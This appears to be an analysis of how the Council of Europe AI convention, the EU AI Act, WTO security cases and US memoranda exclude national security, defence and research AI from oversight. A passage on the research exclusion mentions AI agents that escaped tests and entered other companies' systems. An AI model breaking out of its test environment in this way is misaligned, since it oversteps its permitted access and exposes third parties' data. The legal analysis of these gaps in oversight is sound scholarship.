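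Paragraph 4 reads in full, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. Governments cannot choose to bring defence under the convention. They could apply the same safeguards to their armies through domestic law, but the other parties would have no basis in the treaty for asking how those rules worked.

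Paragraph 4 also lacks any condition about human rights law, which gives a government a small reason to classify an activity as defence when it could be either defence or national security. A military cyber unit that watches foreign networks and trains for war could count as both. If the United States were a party, it would presumably rely on paragraph 4 to exempt the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, since the laboratory works on nuclear weapons.

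The research exclusion, in paragraph 3, is the one most likely to matter in a frontier developer's daily work. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are "not yet made available for use", unless a test or similar activity is run in a way that could interfere with people's rights, democracy or the rule of law. The comparable exception in the AI Act covers testing in "real world conditions", whereas the convention's depends on what the testing could do to people. The convention's wording fits the summer's accidents better, because an AI agent that escapes from a test and enters another company's systems can reach private data, whether or not it does. A developer could answer that it designed its test to stay sealed, and that the convention refers to tests "undertaken in such a way" as to create the risk. That answer looks weak, because a badly sealed test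 has the potential to do harm whatever its designers meant.

The research exclusion can also end once developers make a system available. According to the Explanatory Report, such systems must in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development", so release would bring the earlier work into scope. It is less clear whether the convention covers a model that is only deployed internally. Such a model is arguably "available for use", but neither Article 3 nor the Explanatory Report settles the point.

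Two provisions continue to apply during research. Article 13 calls on parties to enable supervised test environments. Under Article 25(2), parties exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts". A government could use this clause to warn others about an accident with an unreleased model.

### What the Explanatory Report adds

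Paragraph 32, the report's longest comment on the exclusions, is about national security. The exclusion can cover a contractor as well as an agency, as in the AI Act. But the drafters also set out what they think international law still requires. A security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, to the extent that the state's existing treaties require this.

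The same paragraph narrows the exclusion, which applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to national security. Dual-use systems remain within the convention insofar as they are intended for other purposes. If an intelligence agency and an asylum office used the same translation system, the convention would cover its use only at the asylum office. This is a sensible rule for general-purpose models, though the drafters did not explain whether the developer's or the user's intention counts.

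The convention also covers regular law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, but only if the state's national security interests "are not at stake". Police who use AI to search a burglary suspect's phone clearly have to comply. If the suspect belongs to a group that the government considers a threat to the state, the same search could fall outside the convention.

Paragraphs 33 to 35 add that excluded research should still follow human rights law, domestic law and the ethical standards of science. Paragraph 36 similarly states that international law still covers military AI.

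The convention's explanatory report states at the outset that it is not "an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help readers understand it. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) argues that the report can still serve as context or as a supplementary aid under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, because states negotiated and adopted the report together with the treaty. The report's status matters most for dual-use systems, because the sentence that keeps them in scope appears there and not in Article 3. If a government claimed that a whole commercial model was outside the convention because its intelligence agencies used one copy, the claim would contradict the report, but the treaty's own words would not clearly rule it out.

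### Companies and the choice in Article 3(1)(b)

A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires it only to "address risks and impacts". It can do so either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

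The option of "other appropriate measures" could require very little. According to the Explanatory Report, the duty is binding and requires more than acknowledging that risks exist, but a party need not pass new laws and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, complain that neither the treaty nor the report explains what would be enough. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the options clearly, since a state also has discretion over how it applies the chapters to companies.

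This choice may well matter more to frontier developers than the security exclusion, because it affects everything they do commercially, while the exclusion would shield only work related to security. They train their models mostly for the general market, so most of their work comes under Article 3(1)(b). A government that wanted to spare them could choose other measures and point to voluntary commitments, without ever mentioning national security.

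According to the Explanatory Report, the strict rule covers work that a company does under a contract with a public authority, so the whole convention applies to that work. Paragraph 4 excludes work for a defence ministry, and under paragraph 2 the government may leave out work for an intelligence agency. In practice, the strict rule would apply to the models that tax offices, schools and public hospitals use.

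Only three signatories have declared a choice, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act and other EU law.

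The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have declared nothing yet, and need not do so until they ratify.

### Reports and meetings, but no inspection

Article 24 requires each party to report periodically to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of government representatives set up by the convention. The reports cover what the party has done to carry out the two scope rules for public authorities and companies. The article does not refer to the security exclusion, so a government apparently need not list the activities it has left out or admit that there are any.

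The parties have not yet adopted the rules of procedure that will determine the format of the reports and what happens to them. They must do so by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, so a single government could block a demanding format or any question about how often a party relies on paragraph 2.

The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expected parties to take them into account in good faith. The Conference would be the obvious place to agree on what "national security interests" means. It has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. Parties must settle disagreements about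 the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means, as the treaty does not send disputes to a court.

Neither the Conference nor the Council of Europe's staff can demand a developer's documents, test a model or visit a site. Article 26 leaves supervision to national bodies, which must be independent and impartial and have the powers and resources they need. The drafters accepted that such a body could be part of a government department, as long as it was functionally independent.

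The convention therefore provides for self-reporting by governments and mild peer questioning, but not for inspections. For frontier AI, the security exclusion would let a government omit some material from its report.

A person can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights about an intelligence service's use of AI, even if the government has relied on Article 3(2), because Article 21 leaves existing human rights obligations untouched. But the court acts on complaints, and people rarely know that a secret system has singled them out. The court also has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay, the signatories from outside the Council of Europe.

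### How the text came about

The Committee of Ministers started the process in 2019 by setting up an expert committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In its study, published in December 2020, the expert committee suggested a framework convention as one option, meaning a treaty that sets out broad principles and leaves the details to states. According to Stoyanova, it gave three reasons in favour of this option: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid regulation could hold back innovation.

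A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers, but the observer states could also join drafting sessions held without those representatives.

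The published drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of the specific rights, and neither returned. Babická and Giacomin add that the original version explicitly covered the design and development of AI systems, so the research exclusion is a retreat.

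It is harder to say who was responsible for these limits on the convention's scope. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the convention to cover only public authorities and companies acting for them. If those reports are right, Article 3(1)(b) looks like a compromise, since it covers other companies but lets each state decide how. They also say the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed only for national security and defence, to match the AI Act.

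Civil-society groups complained that American involvement had weakened the safeguards and shut them out of the drafting. Nobody outside the talks can properly check whether it weakened the safeguards. When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the negotiating papers, it replied in April 2025 that the states' positions were not public. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, had defended the secrecy in 2023, saying that delegates need to take positions without being quoted in public. The secrecy was not specific to AI, since the Council of Europe had rejected a proposal to publish such papers as early as the 1960s.

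### Objections and the drafters' reply

Babická and Giacomin object to all three exclusions. They call the national security exclusion a "blanket exemption" and contrast it with the case-by-case test that the European Court of Human Rights usually applies to restrictions on rights. They concede that the court has not been consistent about how much freedom it allows governments in security cases. They also fear that states will cite national security to avoid their human rights obligations. Non-governmental organisations and UN experts have already documented states doing this with AI.

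Some critics of the AI convention's exclusions accept that the Council of Europe has no say over military spending, alliances or the conduct of operations, but argue that its human rights law still applies to armies. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if that convention did not apply in war. They also point out that technology often begins in the military and later finds civilian uses. They object to the research exclusion because nobody checks a system early on, so it may violate human rights by design by the time it reaches users.

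The Explanatory Report responds to concerns about the exclusions in much the same way each time, by stating that other law continues to apply. This addresses the fear that the exclusions legalise violations, since paragraph 2 itself refers to human rights law. It is a less convincing reason for dropping the convention's practical duties, because an intelligence service could assess the risks of its AI and answer to an independent overseer without publishing anything. For defence, the drafters gave no reason beyond the Statute. The Statute limits what the organisation can work on, but it also makes human rights a central part of that work, and the drafters did not explain why the limit should prevail.

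Babická and Giacomin want governments to apply the convention as far as possible to research and defence. A government that ratifies the convention could apply it to research through its own law. For defence, it could only copy the convention's rules, because paragraph 4 excludes defence from the treaty.

### Signatures, ratification and the EU's position

In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories: the EU, five non-European states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Six of the observer states, among them Australia and Mexico, had not signed. China did not take part in the negotiations, and it could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

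Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records its consent on 11 March, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May, during a ministerial session in Chișinău. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification.

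The EU intends to join the convention on behalf of its 27 member states, which would not join separately. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission reasons that the Union has exclusive power to conclude the convention because it covers largely the same ground as the AI Act. The proposal describes both instruments as excluding activities "exclusively related to national security, military and research", although Article 3 of the convention doesn't contain the word "exclusively". The EU will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If it doesn't get them, the Commission will propose that the member states join alongside it.

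Under the proposal's fourth recital, the Commission should also refrain, in meetings of the Conference, from "discussing or taking any position on" AI activities related to the protection of national security interests. The reason is that national security belongs to the member states, which is also the reason for the competence clause in the AI Act. Each member state may send one representative to accompany the Commission's delegation, but the delegation speaks for the Union.

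This arrangement makes the permission in paragraph 2 largely irrelevant for the 27 EU member states. Germany and France, for example, could not bring their intelligence services under the convention because they would not be parties. The Union would be a party, but it has no authority over those services. If another government asked the Conference how European agencies use frontier models, the Commission would have to decline to answer.

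## Who decides what counts as national security

If the Commission has to decline such questions in the Conference, each government will in practice decide for itself what its national security covers. Some treaties explicitly give governments that power. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. In certain circumstances, it lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The words "which it considers" make the clause at least partly self-judging, because they refer to the state's own opinion. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no such words, so the Strasbourg court can test the government's claim.

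How much an exclusion covers in practice depends on whether a court can test the government's claim that it applies. Suppose a government announces that a company's next training run is a national security matter. Under a fully self-judging clause, the announcement is enough to exclude it. If a court can test the claim, the government has to explain the threat and how the training run relates to it, and it may lose. Having to explain probably discourages some weak claims.

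Neither the AI Act nor the Framework Convention contains a phrase such as "it considers". This omission matters a good deal for the AI Act because the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what EU laws mean. The convention does not require its parties to take disputes to a court, so its exclusion is self-judging in practice, though not in its wording.

### The Court of Justice in October 2020

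The leading EU cases are about telephone and internet records. Laws in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium required telecoms companies to keep records of everybody's communications and location, or to hand them over in bulk to security agencies. The challengers included Privacy International, a British campaign group, and La Quadrature du Net, a French one, and national courts referred the cases to the EU's Court of Justice. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states.

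The Court rejected that argument on 6 October 2020. According to European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020), the treaty's exclusion covers what intelligence agencies do themselves to safeguard national security, but not what a service provider does when a national law orders it to help. EU law already governed how the companies handled their customers' data, and the government's reason for giving the order did not change that.

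The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) summarises the rule that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention or transmission of these records, even to safeguard national security. The Court allowed an exception, however, for a state that faces a serious threat to national security which is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Such a state may order companies to retain everyone's records for a limited time, but a court or independent body must be able to review the order, including whether the threat is real.

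If the AI Act had simply excluded "national security", a court following these rulings would probably have exempted an intelligence agency that builds and runs its own software. A company that supplied software to an agency would have remained under the Act.

### How "regardless of the type of entity" got into the Act

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in Article 2(3) prevents that result by extending the exclusion to private suppliers. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, traces the phrase to the ePrivacy Regulation, a planned law on electronic communications that never passed. In 2021, within months of the rulings, the member states proposed an exclusion in that regulation for both public and private bodies, and the AI Act's clause is almost a copy of it.

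The Commission's original April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only military systems. Member state governments added a national security exclusion later that year and then had to defend it. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. It reports that on 18 November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

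Agence Europe reported that the position the member states settled on that same day already exempted AI for the military, defence and national security, as several of them had wanted. When ministers formally adopted the position, IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, listed the exemption among the important changes and said it clarified the Act's scope. The European Parliament resisted the exemption in the final talks of December 2023, but a source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

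The leaked minutes are good evidence of which governments pressed for the exclusion, but the article does not identify who wrote the phrase about entities. It also overstates the exclusion's effect by saying that no restrictions on surveillance in public spaces remain if a state "deems it necessary" for national security. That would let each state decide for itself whether the exclusion applies, and Article 2(3) contains no such wording. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted in the article, doubts that the exemptions will matter much in practice because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is less reassured because oversight mostly begins after a violation has happened.

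### The case for a narrow reading

Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion contradicts the 2020 rulings, which interpret the EU treaties and so rank above the AI Act. She adds that the Court has long required any security exception to EU law to be interpreted strictly. On this view, the Court could make the exclusion consistent with those rulings once someone brings a suitable case.

The prediction is plausible, but the contradiction is less clear than she suggests. The 2020 cases involved companies that an EU law already covered, and the question was whether a government could exempt them by citing national security. The Court did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence agency. Legislators are generally free to leave an activity out of a statute, and they explicitly left this one out of the AI Act.

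The Court would therefore find it easier to interpret the words around the phrase. It could require a government to show that a system really serves national security, in the demanding sense the Court gave the term in 2020, and serves nothing else. A contractor could then rely on the exclusion only for a fairly small set of products.

EU data protection law offers another route, because the 2020 rulings limit its national security exclusion. Verfassungsblog gives the example of a security agency feeding records collected by an internet provider into an AI system. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply there, even if the AI Act does not. This helps the people whose data the system processes, but data protection law has no test for whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack.

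Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many companies will use the exclusion. A supplier that serves both police forces and intelligence agencies would need one product that complies with the Act and another that need not, and she expects the second to be unprofitable. That may be true of cameras or databases, but it seems less true of language models, judging by Claude Gov. The Commission and national authorities have to apply the exclusion until a case reaches the Court, and they may do so quite differently from one country to the next.

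### Trade law: Russia's transit restrictions

Trade lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state can be the only judge of its own security claim. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) states that no panel had interpreted Article XXI before a case that Ukraine brought against Russia at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2016. Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan to detour through Belarus and banned the transit of some goods altogether.

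Russia offered almost no defence of the restrictions as trade measures. It argued that the panel had no power to look further because Russia had invoked Article XXI. It described the emergency only indirectly, through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, lost control of a border, refugees and sanctions. Its representative explained that this avoided disclosing information.

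*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel report, begins with the wording of Article XXI(b) of the GATT. The words "which it considers necessary" precede a list of three circumstances: action relating to nuclear materials, action relating to arms traffic and military supplies, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". On the widest reading, those words also apply to the list, so the invoking state would decide whether there was a war. The panel rejected this reading because the list exists to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do so if the state decided whether its conditions were met. Whether a war is under way is also a fact that outsiders can establish.

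The panel then divided the decision between itself and the state:

- Whether there was an emergency was for the panel to decide. It had to be something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability; political or economic quarrels were not enough. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation between Russia and Ukraine as involving armed conflict, so this condition was met.
- Russia could generally define its own essential security interests, but in good faith. A state cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state has to explain itself.
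- The panel asked whether the restrictions were at least plausible as protection for those interests, and found that they were.
- Russia alone could judge whether the restrictions were necessary.

Russia won, although the panel called its explanation only "minimally satisfactory". Ukraine had argued that the restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel accepted that they were a direct response to the agreement but saw the agreement as part of the same breakdown in relations.

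A panel report of June 2020, which Weiler and colleagues also reprint, suggests that the review was more than a formality. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar and cited its security to defend its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's programmes. The panel could not see how failing to prosecute protected Saudi security, and rejected that part of the defence.

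### Steel, and the American refusal

The Russia panel observed that states had mostly invoked Article XXI(b)(iii) in real conflicts and crises rather than in ordinary trade disputes. By the time the panel reported, the United States had imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, including imports from allies, citing national security. In 2019 the Canadian Bar Association counted six pending WTO disputes over these tariffs. It thought the United States would struggle to show either good faith, given President Trump's Twitter posts about his motives, or an emergency as the panel had defined it.

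In December 2022, World Trade Organization (WTO) panels ruled against the United States in disputes brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye over its steel and aluminium tariffs. They found that a worldwide glut of the two metals was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. It also appealed, although the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A panel ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending.

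The United States had already taken this position as a third party in the Russia case. It called a security claim "non-justiciable", meaning that no outside tribunal could rule on it, because states had agreed to a self-judging text. The EU disagreed, arguing that the words "which it considers" apply only to the word "necessary" and that a panel should ask whether the state could plausibly hold the opinion it claimed. China accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but urged "extreme caution".

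A Court of Justice ruling is harder to ignore than a WTO panel ruling, because national courts have to follow it and the Court can fine a government that does not comply. The WTO panels' reasoning may be as good, but their rulings did not lead the United States to remove any of its tariffs. Most frontier developers are American, so a treaty that let an international body review security claims about their models would need the consent of the United States, which refused such review of its steel tariffs.

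Article XXI(a) lets a state withhold information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The panel's main argument against a self-judging reading does not apply to this paragraph, which has no list of circumstances. Reviewers of AI depend on information, so a similar clause in an AI treaty could block them more effectively than an exclusion of military systems.

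Trade law has one modest safeguard that the AI Act and the Framework Convention lack. Under the WTO's agreement on services, states must inform a council of members "to the fullest extent possible" of most of their security measures and of when those measures end.

### National security and public security

The AI Act excludes national security, but Recital 24 places public security within its scope, so the distinction between the two helps determine whether the Act applies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice defined national security as the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population.

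Public security is a similar concept. Another EU regulation, on the free flow of non-personal data, describes it as a response to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to institutions, essential services or the survival of the population. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court treats a threat as one to national security if it is unusually serious, present or foreseeable, and arises from specific circumstances. It treats the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime as a matter of public security.

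This distinction suits an order to retain phone records, which a government can issue when a threat appears and withdraw when it passes. It suits the AI Act badly because a company putting a system on the market has to know then whether the Act applies, perhaps years before anybody knows what threat the system will meet. Vogiatzoglou points out that nobody can draw a line that depends on timing before the system exists.

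The WTO panel, which did not need to separate national security from public security, counted "the maintenance of law and public order internally" among a state's essential security interests. EU law would often treat this as public security. If a court used the panel's definition to interpret the AI Act, the Act's national security exclusion would cover more activities, even though the panel is usually remembered for limiting security claims.

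### Border surveillance

Trade law does not govern these uses of AI, but the panel's method can be applied to them by analogy. For example, an AI system might watch a land border and alert guards to people who cross it. Ordinary irregular crossings are a permanent condition, so under the Court's definition they are a matter of public security at most. If a hostile neighbour deliberately sends crowds across, the situation comes much closer to national security.

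In 2020, the Court ruled on a related claim in a case against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had cited law and order and internal security when they refused to take in asylum seekers under an EU scheme. It held that a state cannot decide the scope of those responsibilities alone, without any control by the EU's institutions. A government that invokes national security for the border system should therefore expect to have to show what has changed at that border. The justification would also have to hold for as long as the exemption lasts, so a six-month crisis would not easily justify a system that stays in place for ten years.

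The WTO panel's approach would be more lenient once there was an emergency. The panel accepted very little explanation from Russia because its border was insecure and next to an armed conflict. With no conflict nearby, the government would have to explain much more, and a general wish to control migration would probably not be enough.

### A cyber-defence tool run by a civilian agency

Suppose a civilian agency uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in the networks of hospitals and power companies. Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the work, not on the agency's civilian status. Most of this work is routine protection against criminals, and EU law already regulates that kind of cybersecurity, so the Act would cover the tool.

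The case is harder when a foreign state attacks the power grid and the agency uses the same tool against the intrusion. The attack could meet the Court's definition, since it threatens an essential function of the state. But the tool would then have two purposes, and the exclusion requires an exclusive one. The agency could set up a separate copy for the national security work, which might well qualify, while the original stayed under the Act. A panel using the WTO's method would ask whether the attack amounted to an emergency in international relations, which everyday hacking would not, however much damage it did.

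### Tests of whether a commercial model can help build weapons

Governments want to test whether a chatbot could help somebody make a nerve agent or a nuclear device. The purpose of these tests is plainly national security, so a ministry's own scientists would have a good claim that EU law does not apply to their work.

The model itself remains on general sale, so its developer still has its own duty under the AI Act to assess such risks. Under the Court's 2020 reasoning, which fits well here, a company does not lose a duty under EU law because a security agency is interested in the same subject or has asked the company for help. If a government told a developer to withhold its own risk assessment from the Commission, the Court would probably hold that the order is subject to review under EU law, as it did with the orders to telecoms companies.

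The government's own results are much easier to withhold. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to the essential interests of its security", a rule very like GATT Article XXI(a). The Court still expects governments to show that they need to rely on Article 346, but they could easily do so for a list of the questions that made a model describe a working weapon. The Commission could test the same model itself and might reach the same findings, though it would have to judge them without the ministry's classified knowledge.

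## US rules for AI in national security systems

US guidance bases the exclusion on which government computer the AI runs on, so agencies rarely have to argue about whether a security interest is genuine. National security systems have their own AI rules, but the White House withdrew the main public part of them in June 2026. The replacement was due in September and does not seem to have been published.

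### The legal definition

The definition is in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the main statute on protecting government computers, though much of the wording goes back to a law of 1996. A national security system is an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf, and that meets at least one of these conditions:

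- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security.
- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.
- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Routine administrative and business systems, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, do not count under the fifth condition.

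Whether a system counts as a national security system depends little on who owns it. Venado doesn't belong to the armed forces, but it meets the last condition because it runs on a classified network. GenAI.mil is harder to categorize because people use it for different kinds of work. A sergeant who uses it to draft a leave policy is doing routine administration, while an officer who uses it to compare plans for an operation may be doing work critical to a military mission. The agency that runs the system decides whether it qualifies, using a guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nobody outside the executive branch has to confirm that decision, so the test is close to self-judging in practice.

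### What the budget office's guidance leaves out

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and technology, issued memorandum M-24-10, its first binding guidance on agencies' use of AI. Agencies had to test and monitor any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and stop using it if they could not meet the memorandum's minimum practices.

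The Trump administration replaced this in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept more of the structure than its critics expected. It has one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the AI, keep a trained human in charge and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

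Neither memorandum covers AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system, so the exclusion depends on where the model is installed. M-25-21 would apply if a civilian agency used a commercial model on an ordinary network to help decide benefit claims, but not if an intelligence agency used the same model on a classified network to help decide whom to watch. The guidance also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, even for their unclassified work.

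M-25-21's exclusion of national security systems has very little effect on international review, because the memo creates none. It binds agencies rather than developers, and agencies check their own compliance and report to the Office of Management and Budget. The exclusion does leave outsiders with less evidence. A foreign expert can look up which AI the Department of Veterans Affairs uses, but has no comparable list for the Pentagon.

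### The lists that came with NSM-25

The Biden administration filled this gap on 24 October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). The memorandum set out three aims: to lead the world in safe AI, to use AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to build a stable framework for international AI governance. It had a classified annex, but the working rules were in a public companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security.

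The framework prohibited agencies from using AI in national security systems to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics
- infer somebody's emotional state from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason
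- infer somebody's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

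A further list named uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. These were allowed, but only with a risk assessment, testing and human oversight, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. They included:

- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another danger to national security
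- influencing decisions on immigration status or entry to the country
- working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and devices that somebody could unintentionally turn into weapons
- writing or deploying malicious software that could copy or improve itself, or attack, without human oversight
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Several of the prohibitions did less than they appear to. The ban on "unlawfully" suppressing speech, for example, covered only conduct that was already illegal. The prohibitions on nuclear decisions, casualty estimates and emotion recognition had more substance, as did the high-impact list, whose items on weapons materials and self-replicating code overlap with the risks that the European Commission wants model providers to assess. The government enforced the rules itself, and no foreign body took part. But because the lists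 were public, an ally or a journalist could ask whether an agency was following them.

### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after an executive order on frontier models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so the framework and its lists went too. The new policy has four pillars:

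- Adoption. Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced frontier models to national security staff "without delay".
- Adaptation. They should start from commercial or open-source AI, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- Assurance. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no vendor may be able to interfere with it.
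- Accountability. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", which means the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". The last phrase covers more than the statutory category of national security systems. A civilian agency with a security mission could therefore come under the four pillars even for work on other systems, where M-25-21 presumably also applies.

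The memorandum creates no rights against the government, as is standard in such documents, so nobody can go to court to enforce it. Its fourth pillar is also more general than the old prohibitions. The memorandum bars agencies from unlawful surveillance but doesn't single out emotion recognition or casualty estimates, and it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 still contains a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

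### Documents due on 3 September

NSPM-11 leaves the detail to other documents, three of which were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The Secretary of War was to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The third document was to be a classified annex.

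By late November there was no public sign of the governance policy or the updated directive. The drafters may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished the documents and kept them internal. By design, outsiders can't tell whether the annex exists. The Pentagon did publish other AI rules in the same weeks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective 8 September, that requires humans to review AI-written changes to safety-critical code and teams to record which models they used.

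The governance policy may turn out less permissive than the memorandum's tone suggests. NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to "maximize consistency" with the rules for other government systems, such as the budget office's M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". The policy could therefore bring impact assessments and pre-deployment testing back to classified networks. Until it is published, there is no public government-wide rule on which uses of AI in national security systems need extra scrutiny.

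The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 presumably remains in force for now. The original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the text the Federation of American Scientists published at the time. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

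Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 to warn against rapidly rewriting the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his summary of the current procedures, which are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow an operator to end an engagement and resist tampering. He thought that weakening the reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expected that the update could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a smaller change because people can't agree on what "autonomous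 weapons" means.

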